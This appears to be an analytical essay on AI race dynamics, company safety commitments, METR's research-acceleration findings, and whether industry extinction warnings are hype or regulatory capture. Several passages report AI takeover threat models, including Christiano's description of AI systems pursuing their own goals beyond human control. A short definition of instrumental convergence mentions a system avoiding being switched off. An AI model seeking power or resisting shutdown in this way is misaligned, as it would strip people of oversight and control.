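Suppose two companies, A and B, are racing with μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Each can take full precautions (s = 1) or cut them by a fifth (s = 0.8). If only A cuts precautions, B wins only when its capability exceeds A's by more than 0.2, which has a probability of 0.8²/2, or 32%. A company's payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by its own safety level.

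| A's safety | B's safety | A's chance of winning | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 68% | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 32% | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If B is careful, A gets 0.54 by cutting and 0.50 by being careful. If B cuts, A gets 0.40 by cutting and 0.32 by being careful. So A does better by cutting, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore cut and get 0.40, although each would get 0.50 if both were careful.

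If they can choose any level of safety, they go further. With n teams that don't know anyone's capability, each settles at

s = μ / (n × e)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. For A and B that is 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster and a payoff of 0.25 each. A third company would lower safety to a third and raise the risk to 67%. Halving the enmity between A and B, on the other hand, would bring them back to full safety, because neither would then gain enough by beating the other to justify the risk.

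Armstrong and his colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If A knows that its capability is 0.3 ahead of B's, it can choose a safety level of 0.3 without being overtaken, even if B takes no precautions. At e = 1, it will choose no higher level. The average gap between two numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is a third, so the average risk of disaster is 67%, compared with 50% when neither company knows the gap. Published benchmark scores may therefore unintentionally increase the risk, because they let every company see how close its rivals are.

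In the model, the winner takes everything, any caution slows a company down, the companies choose once and can't make a binding agreement, and no government interferes. Several of these assumptions are wrong for companies that sell software. OpenAI still took in $10 billion in a quarter when Anthropic took in $17 billion, so second place is worth a lot. Hospitals and banks may pay extra for a safer agent. Companies also release AI models every few months, so each can respond to what the others did last time. The 50% figure is therefore not a forecast. The model does show that a company can skimp on safety even if it understands the danger and cares about it, and that preventing this would require changing the number of competitors, how much each minds losing, or their inability to make a deal.

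### Has competition changed what companies do?

Some direct evidence comes from the companies' own policies. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its models need. The new version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly admits the change and judges that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise much. This is in effect a conditional version of company A's reasoning, though it does not show that OpenAI has ever used the clause.

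Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it gave up a 2023 promise not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were ready. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that commitments by one company alone made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead. Evidence of this kind is rarely clearer, because an executive named competition as a reason for weakening a specific commitment. But executives may also cite competition because it reflects better on them than other reasons would.

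The best evidence that testing has become shorter is a Financial Times report from April 2025. People familiar with OpenAI's testing told the newspaper that staff and outside testers had only days to evaluate some new models, when they used to have months. They attributed the change to competition. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Shorter tests may therefore be no worse, and outsiders cannot tell from the number of days alone.

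Companies have also held models back. In 2019 OpenAI, fearing misuse, released only a small version of GPT-2 at first and waited nine months to release the largest. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws, only to selected organisations that could use it to fix them. Both companies were ahead of their competitors at the time, and in the race model a leader can use its lead to work on safety. Neither case shows what a company would do if it had just fallen behind.

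### Is the spending producing better models?

In the autumn of 2026, staff of the evaluator METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and looked at internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

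The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR suggested that this was because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do.

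Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not carry over to messier work.

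Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's evaluators disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This may be good for safety because it slows the spread of powerful methods, but it is also a case of competition making a company's safety harder for outsiders to check.

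In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, worked out what doubling the pace of progress would imply. Progress comes partly from using more computation to train models and partly from better methods, which get more out of each unit of computation. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If computation still contributes one, methods must contribute three to raise the total from two to four, so they must improve three times as fast.

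Better methods depend on computers for experiments as well as on researchers' labour. Cotra assumes that the two inputs matter equally and that progress on methods grows with the square root of each. Tripling the rate of progress without more computers for experiments would then take nine times (3²) as much labour. Her range is four to nine times at the start, and perhaps ten now that the easiest ideas have been found. Anthropic's staff informally estimated about twelve. Cotra calls her own figure very uncertain, and it depends on a simple formula that nobody has tested at such speeds. She also thinks that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

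The finding bears on Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as before AI contributed much. In August the company said publicly that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the same report allowed that the true figure might be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the acceleration threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

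Spending seems to be making AI systems more capable, at least at one company and on well-specified tasks. The effect is less direct than buying more chips to train a better model, since training computation did not drive the change. But AI systems now help with research, and a company that could not pay for the chips they run on would lose that help.

### If it is a bubble

Cory Doctorow's explanation of the AI boom doesn't depend on the technology being very good. Investors pay more for a company they expect to grow, so a technology giant that has run out of new customers has to give them another reason to expect growth, and AI is the latest. Transformer quotes him as saying that the main goal is "to keep the market convinced that your company will continue to grow" until the next bubble arrives. The Transformer essay objects that he leaves out the AI companies' revenue, which had been growing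 five- to tenfold a year. This is a fair reply to the idea that the expectation of growth has no basis, but the revenue could still be far too small to justify the sums committed.

Share prices in autumn 2026 suggest that many investors had doubts. On 30 October, companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of AI spending and partly because of a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. On 5 November, the broader Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record. On 4 December, after the news about OpenAI's revenue, Nvidia fell 8% and CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity for AI, fell 12%. Nvidia had other troubles that week, including its chief executive's appearance before a Senate committee. The research firm Gartner has warned that much of the spending may never pay off, according to Stanciuc.

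Productivity figures give the sceptics more support than share prices do. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money goes on imports. Including the effect of the accompanying rise in the stock market, the gain was about 0.6%. He calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". If AI were already transforming most work, those signs should be larger and clearer. But the figures are also compatible with slow adoption of a capable technology, and a model could become very good at breaking into networks with little effect on an economy-wide average.

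The hundreds of billions of dollars invested in language models are weak evidence of what the models can do, because investors follow each other and fear missing out. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that the technology will justify the spending, and that investors would spend this much with a probability of 90% if it will and 60% if it won't. Seeing the investment moves the odds from 1:1 to 90:60, which raises the probability from 50% to only 60%. A proof that passes a checker is far better evidence of a model's abilities.

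Companies must pay rent and interest whether or not investors have judged well, so they are under pressure to release systems either way. If Doctorow is right about motives, the pressure may be even greater, because a company that must keep investors convinced needs to keep launching impressive products. Someone can therefore believe there is a bubble and still expect companies to release systems too early.

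After a crash, OpenAI could not easily raise tens of billions a year, orders for chips would fall, and developers would train fewer very large models. Weaker companies would fail or merge, and the race model predicts more caution when there are fewer competitors. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, warned in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article that the damage would spread to the rest of the economy because so many companies now borrow to build.

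A crash would not remove existing models. Their parameters are files, some of which anyone can download, and running a trained model costs far less than training a new one. A crash might also make the models cheaper to use. If a bankrupt company's chips cost $30,000 each and last five years, the company needed $6,000 a year from each chip to break even, before running costs. A buyer who gets them at a fifth of the price would need $1,200, and could charge users less.

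The companies most desperate for cash might also cut spending on testing and monitoring, which bring in no immediate revenue. Doctorow expects the crash itself to do harm, because employers will lose the AI that replaced their workers after the people who knew how to do the work have left.

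## Statements and surveys: are the industry's warnings hype?

The heads of several companies that sell AI have said it could kill everyone. According to the hype explanation, these warnings make commercial sense because a product that could end the world must be very powerful, which impresses customers and investors. If this explanation is right, people who think language models are stochastic parrots can dismiss the warnings as advertising.

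### What the critics say

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. He meant criticism that accepts the seller's claim that a product is revolutionary but replaces the promised benefits with disasters. His main targets were academics and journalists. Vice later applied the word to AI, remarking that people tell you a technology could ruin us all "when they're selling something". NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* describes Vinsel's 2024 complaint that many other researchers denounce the harms of technology but then study the latest hyped invention, which hardly anyone uses yet.

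In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited the 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper in support. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) responded in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" leads people to trust the systems too much and to blame the software instead of its builders. They wanted regulation to address harms that were already happening, including the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the concentration of power. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter promoted a view of AI that benefited the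 institute's supporters. The Reuters article, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, names Elon Musk's foundation as a major donor to the institute.

Bender and Hanna give the fullest version of this explanation in *The AI Con*. They call talk of p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI will kill us all, "a ruse". They think it makes AI's builders look powerful and distracts everyone else from daily harms. One of their examples is Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his young daughters in January 2020. The police had trusted a search of 49 million photos that wrongly matched his driving licence photo to footage of a thief.

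Bender and Hanna write that some sellers of AI "seem to believe their own marketing", but their concern is that the marketing works. In an interview with KQED, they described AI's boosters and its doomers as two sides of the same coin. The science writer John Horgan is harsher. In *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School* (2026), he compares the heads of AI companies to mobsters running a protection racket, since they promise to protect people from a threat they are creating.

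### Insincere, useful or false

People who call the warnings hype may mean that the speakers don't believe them, that the speakers benefit from them, or that they are false. None of these claims implies another. Suppose a locksmith tells a householder that burglars are working in her street. The warning helps him sell locks, but he may believe it and be right. If he made it up, not knowing that burglars had broken into two houses that week, he is insincere but the warning is true. A neighbour with nothing to sell may sincerely repeat a false rumour. An apprentice who invents burglars as a joke and loses his job for it is insincere but gains nothing.

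The locksmith's interest still matters to a householder who has no other information. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that burglars are about. If her neighbour would warn her 90% of the time when there are burglars and 10% of the time when there are none, the neighbour's warning should raise her estimate to 50%. If the locksmith would warn her 90% of the time when there are burglars and 80% of the time when there are none, his warning should raise it only to 11%. Learning that he sells locks makes his warning nearly useless as evidence, but she would need other evidence, such as police records, to go below the 10% she started with.

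Bender and Hanna clearly make the second claim, and they also make the third. In *Beyond the Hype*, a summary of their book, they state that AI is not going to kill us all but climate change might. To support that, they need evidence about AI systems, which the motives of the people selling them don't provide.

If the hype explanation is right and companies issue warnings for profit, the warnings should have begun with people who profit from them. They should become more forceful when companies are raising money and stop when they hurt profits. Few people with nothing to gain should support them.

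### Warnings from before the companies existed

The warnings began long before anyone could make money from them. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener imagined a machine that plays a war game by rules that don't match what its owners want. It might win on points while sacrificing everything they cared about, even their country's survival. Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had publicly refused to help with weapons research, so he is unlikely to have been trying to sell the technology.

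Work on AI risk had little funding even in 2015. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, two of the main groups working on the subject, each had a budget of about $1 million a year. Musk had just given the Future of Life Institute $10 million to distribute to researchers, so the technology industry's money was starting to arrive, but the ideas about AI risk predated it.

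Sam Altman published two blog posts about machine intelligence in February and March 2015, about nine months before he co-founded OpenAI. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that such a machine might wipe people out without hating them, while pursuing some other goal, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. He thought the danger was probably decades away and wanted governments to regulate development. The people he thanked for reading drafts included Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.

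Altman had no AI laboratory to promote when he wrote this, but he ran Y Combinator, which funds technology startups. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, quotes him telling a conference that June that AI would probably end the world but "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". An email that emerged in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI shows that by May 2015 Altman was proposing to Musk that someone other than Google should build the technology first. The posts are therefore decent evidence that he believed the warning before it could help him sell a product, though they are weaker evidence than the same words from Wiener.

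So the first prediction fails. Defenders of the hype explanation can reply that companies adopted an old worry once it became useful to them. That is possible, but then the profit motive would explain only why the warnings spread.

### Who signed, and when

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Bengio is an academic, and Hinton had resigned from Google that month, after about ten years there, so that he could speak freely. Bender and Hanna write that Google had bought Hinton's company, which had no product,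 for $44 million in a secret auction.

Meta's leaders did not sign, although Meta was also spending heavily on AI and would also have stood to gain if warnings of extinction help sell it. Its chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, dismissed the fear of extinction. A defender of the hype explanation might answer that Meta was letting anyone download its models' parameters, which would have been hard to justify if the models were dangerous. Each company's public position may then suit its business, but if so, one can't predict from the profit motive alone that a company will warn about AI.

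The warnings also don't clearly track investment. Bender cites figures showing that private investment in AI rose by 26% in 2024 to a record of about $151 billion. In March 2025 OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion. But Altman's best-known essay of that year, "The Gentle Singularity", is mostly cheerful about superintelligence. Someone who regards boosters and doomers as essentially alike will say that this optimism is hype too. But if alarm and optimism both count as hype, nothing a company says about the future of AI could be evidence against the hype explanation.

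Musk's 2023 warning is the clearest case of one that suited the person giving it. He signed the letter calling for a pause in the same month that he registered xAI. A six-month halt to systems beyond GPT-4 would have held back OpenAI when xAI had barely started. He may well have meant the warning, since he had been saying similar things about AI for almost a decade.

The superintelligence statement of October 2025 is a better test of whether the warnings are hype because it demanded something that would cost AI companies money. The Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the technology was reliably safe and controllable, as Fortune (2025) reported. The institute soon counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of eight Nobel laureates, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. Some AI researchers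 at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, whose decision Business Today (2025) called unusual for someone inside such a company.

Altman did not sign, and neither did other executives who predict superintelligence, according to The AI Track's *Leading AI, Business, and Media Figures Call for Superintelligence Ban*. The statement Altman signed in 2023 required nothing of him, but the ban proposed in this one would have stopped his company from building what it was trying to build. Their absence fits the third prediction of the hype explanation better than anything else in the record. The executives may have had other reasons, such as a belief that a ban would fail or that rivals abroad would ignore it. But someone who fears extinction and also wants to keep a very valuable company has an obvious motive to find such reasons convincing.

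The institute has ties to the industry too. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) notes that institute co-founder Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind. He was later an early investor in Anthropic. An enforced ban would probably lower the value of such investments, so this financial tie counts against the hype explanation.

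The warnings became more specific in November 2026, when Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human preferences, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto just after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the American military. He put the risk for the next year alone at about 10% and said of the algorithm work at AI companies that "they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

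As a board member, Christiano has a closer tie to the industry than most people who give such warnings, but he wants AI companies to stop some of their research, and saying so does not obviously help to sell AI. He also expects AI itself to accelerate progress, which an investor would like to hear (Nichols, 2026, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*). His 10% estimate will be hard to check, since he gives a 90% probability to a year without a takeover.

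### What researchers and forecasters think

Surveys reach many people who have no company to promote. The largest on this subject comes from AI Impacts, a small research group whose funders include donors concerned about AI risk. In late 2023 Katja Grace and her colleagues invited people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 answered, about 15% of those invited. A 2016 survey by Grace and others had 352 responses, 21% of those invited. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) traces the term p(doom) to the 5% median in the 2016 survey. The table gives the questions in shortened form.

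| Year | What the researchers estimated | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Chance that human-level AI has an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction | 5% |
| 2023 | The same | 5% |
| 2023 | Chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| 2023 | The same, within the next 100 years | 5% |
| 2023 | Chance that human inability to control future advanced AI causes such an outcome | 10% |

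The third and last rows can't both be right, because loss of control is only one way for AI to cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Different respondents answered the two questions, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves, but the gap shows how much the answers depend on wording. People probably choose 5% or 10% because these are convenient numbers for "unlikely, but worth worrying about".

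The low response rate, 15%, leaves more room for error. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. Taking the 38% figure, those respondents made up about 6% of everyone invited, so the true share among all invitees could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the others agreed, to 91%, if all of them did. AI Impacts offered payment, which should have attracted some people without strong feelings about the subject. Most respondents were also not pessimists, since about 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

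These results count against the claim that only people with something to sell take the risk seriously. The median was the same in 2016, when few people outside the field had heard of OpenAI, and in 2023, after ChatGPT had brought in a lot of money. But AI researchers have a stake in the field too. Gebru and colleagues wrote in 2023 that academics enjoying the boom were largely "financially beholden to Silicon Valley", and a researcher's standing rises when the field seems important. The survey also took place before the agents and mathematical proofs of 2026, so the same people might answer very differently now.

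*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a later but much smaller survey of 111 AI experts. About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because the arguments persuade people who read them, or because people who are already worried are more likely to read them.

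Forecasters with less at stake gave lower numbers. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events, gave 0.38%. This supports the sceptics, but people with nothing to gain may also have little reason to follow the technology closely. The same superforecasters badly underestimated AI, giving a 2.3% chance that it would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025.

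The researchers whose job is to warn about AI also have funders. In the May 2026 podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna (2026) discussed a panel on extinction that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted. Maréchal, a policy researcher at Northeastern University, said that effective altruists, whose movement tries to do as much good as possible with its money, were paying for fellowships, think tanks and congressional campaigns. Bender advised listeners to look at where the money comes from and said that neither side represented most people. Maréchal also said the effective altruists were quarrelling with the technology industry's right wing, so even by her account, some of the money behind the warnings comes from people who do not want AI to grow faster.

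### What the warnings cost

A warning is better evidence of sincerity when it requires a sacrifice that an insincere person would refuse to make. By this test, the 2023 statement gave almost no evidence of its signers' sincerity, since signing it required no sacrifice and brought good publicity.

Anthropic's documents for its share sale are also weak evidence of what its executives believe. The Guardian reported on 29 September 2026 that the company had told investors AI could pose existential risks to humanity. American securities law lets investors sue a company that leaves a material risk out of its registration statement, so lawyers include almost everything that could go wrong. A company that privately thought extinction was nonsense might still have included the warning. In its November filing, Anthropic stated that it had met its own threshold for accelerating research. That statement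 is more specific, but it also advertises how fast the company is improving its models.

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders as saying that the technology could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). A warning can now become evidence that a company knew of a danger and went ahead. This makes future warnings legally riskier, and so better evidence that the people giving them are sincere. The same isn't true of earlier warnings, unless the people who gave them foresaw such a suit. If executives now become vaguer about extinction,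 that would give some support to the hype explanation, though sincere executives might do the same on legal advice.

On 24 November Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

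A believer in criti-hype would also expect a company to leak a story about models too powerful to release. But the employees who want training to stop are asking for something that would probably reduce the value of their own shares, and they see internal test results that outsiders do not. Axios did not publish those results, so readers learn that informed people are afraid but learn little about whether their fear is justified.

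The best evidence of sincerity comes from people who have given something up. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and policy at OpenAI, left in 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares away, but he didn't know that when he refused. His refusal rules out the simplest version of the charge, that everyone in the industry who warns of danger is pretending. It doesn't show that he is right about the danger, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs, and it isn't evidence either way about Altman's sincerity.

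### Why build it, then?

Critics often treat the companies' own behaviour as the best proof that their warnings are insincere, because a person who really thought a machine might kill everyone would not build it. The companies answer that someone will build it anyway, so it is better for careful people to lead. Altman gave that reason in a May 2015 email for starting what became OpenAI, with Google as the rival. Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, gave a similar reason for starting another company, and called it a bet.

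People can sincerely hold this view and be wrong. It requires that the technology would arrive without them, that a careful leader would make it safer, and that their joining would not make others hurry. In an invented example, the risk of disaster is 20% if a careful company stays out. If it joins, it has a 30% chance of taking the lead and cutting the risk to 10%, but its presence makes its rivals more reckless when they lead. If that raises their risk to 22%, the total is

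0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 22% = 18.4%

and the company was right to join. If it raises their risk to 25%, the total is 20.5%, and the careful company has made everyone slightly less safe. Nobody can measure these effects well enough to tell the cases apart, and people who stand to become very rich are poor judges of the difference.

The history gives some reason for doubt. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, and Anthropic's wanted something safer than OpenAI. As a result, there are three well-funded competitors where there might have been one or two. In the 2013 race model, more competitors make every company less careful. Even if the founders are sincere, Horgan's comparison with a protection racket fits this result fairly well.

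Gebru and colleagues reject the premise that the technology will arrive anyway. They describe the race as "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive", which regulation could change. The signatories of the superintelligence statement also deny that the companies' plans are inevitable, although the two groups disagree about which harms to fear.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

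The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms has support well beyond the 2021 paper. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a Nature editorial that urged people to stop discussing a future doomsday "when AI poses risks today". Such talk distracts only if it uses up concern, time or money that would otherwise have gone to present harms. Researchers have directly tested whether it reduces concern about those harms.

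Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep their tone consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

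The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they also made people rate AI as more capable of immediate harms, by 0.18 points. The strongest evidence for the critics came from the second experiment, where people's ratings of how much immediate harms would matter fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This fall just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe.

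This is good evidence against the idea that readers who worry more about one danger must worry less about others. But each participant saw only five headlines, once, and could rate every danger highly. Legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money, so they can't give every danger high priority. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, likewise concludes that the experiments don't settle how such talk affects political agendas, funding and the attention of regulators.

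*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into premises and finds them largely unsupported. It cites evidence that attention to present harms held steady or grew as talk of extinction spread. This makes a strong distraction effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a weaker one. ChatGPT's release drew attention to AI in general, so present harms might have received even more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction.

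In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, held nine forums on AI. Bender complained on the podcast that one of them was devoted entirely to existential risk, and there Schumer asked everyone for their p(doom). One forum in nine is a real share of senators' time, though it left eight for other matters. Hanna complained that Sanders mentioned data centres and jobs only in passing and spent most of his panel on extinction. But a few weeks earlier he had held a press conference on AI with the leaders of unions for nurses, teachers, flight attendants and car workers, which Maréchal recalled on the same podcast and had thought excellent.

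## Lobbying records: are the warnings a bid to shape regulation?

A company can also profit if its warnings frighten legislators into writing new rules, because a large company can influence those rules or afford to comply with them more easily than its rivals. Critics call this regulatory capture, which means that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit instead of the public's. It is easier to investigate than sincerity because companies leave records when they write to governors, send draft bills to Congress and fund groups that must report their election spending.

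### How an industry gains from regulation

In his classic 1971 article, *The theory of economic regulation*, the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". People now associate the phrase "regulatory capture" with the article, though Stigler did not use it, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

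One of Stigler's examples is the American quota on imported oil, which raised the country's fuel costs by at least $5 billion a year. That was about $24 per person, too little for most people to organise against, while a few refiners gained a great deal. Stigler argued that the refiners preferred a quota to cash from the government because they would have had to share a subsidy with every new refinery, whereas a quota kept the benefit for existing ones. He concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to control who can enter it. The board that regulated American airlines, for instance, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

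The details of a rule can suggest who influenced it. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to loads of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. A truck does the same damage to a road either way, but one that ran between two stations competed with the railway. Stigler had no doubt that the railways influenced the rule.

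In 1983 Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, added an explanation of how such rules win public support. While reviewing regulations in an earlier job, he had been surprised that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in abolishing costly ones. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* compares such regulations to laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists campaign for the laws because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support them because closed bars send customers their way. When critics apply the theory to AI, the researchers who fear extinction are the Baptists and the large AI companies are the bootleggers.

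Compliance costs can help large companies even when a law treats everyone alike. Suppose a law costs every AI developer $10 million a year for lawyers, tests and reports. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, about as much as OpenAI, and 20% for a startup with $50 million. If the law drives away enough small rivals to raise the large company's sales by 1%, that company gains $500 million in revenue. But if the law exempts developers with revenue below $500 million, the startup pays nothing, and the large company gains an advantage only over medium-sized rivals.

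Rules that favor established companies can still protect the public. The economist Sam Peltzman notes that established drug companies can bear the cost of proving a drug safe far better than small innovators can (Conversable Economist, 2022). Few people would conclude that drug companies should stop testing. An essay in ProMarket lists five weaknesses of Stigler's article, the first being its claim that capture is the rule.

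An industry can also capture policy by keeping rules weak or preventing them altogether. The evidence for this would be companies opposing strict laws or asking for loopholes, whereas companies that want barriers against rivals would support strict laws that also cover small developers.

### The accusation and the accusers

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's theory to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that the bootleggers were chief executives who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from startups and open-source software. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's main AI research team, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. He called that fear "a weapon for lobbyists". Around the same time LeCun,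 then at Meta, wrote that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry".

Two years later, in October 2025, the accusation came from David Sacks, President Trump's White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a frenzy of state laws that he said was hurting startups. Many state laws could add up to a heavy burden. If a startup had to spend $200,000 to comply with each of 50 laws, it would pay $10 million, the same as in the example above.

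All four accusers had interests of their own. Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups, including Character.AI, and Ng runs a fund that starts AI companies. Meta was giving away its models' parameters, a practice that strict rules might have stopped. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks still held hundreds of technology investments, many connected with AI, though he denied any conflict of interest. These interests don't refute the accusation, but anyone who dismisses the warnings because of who profits from them has the same reason to dismiss the accusation.

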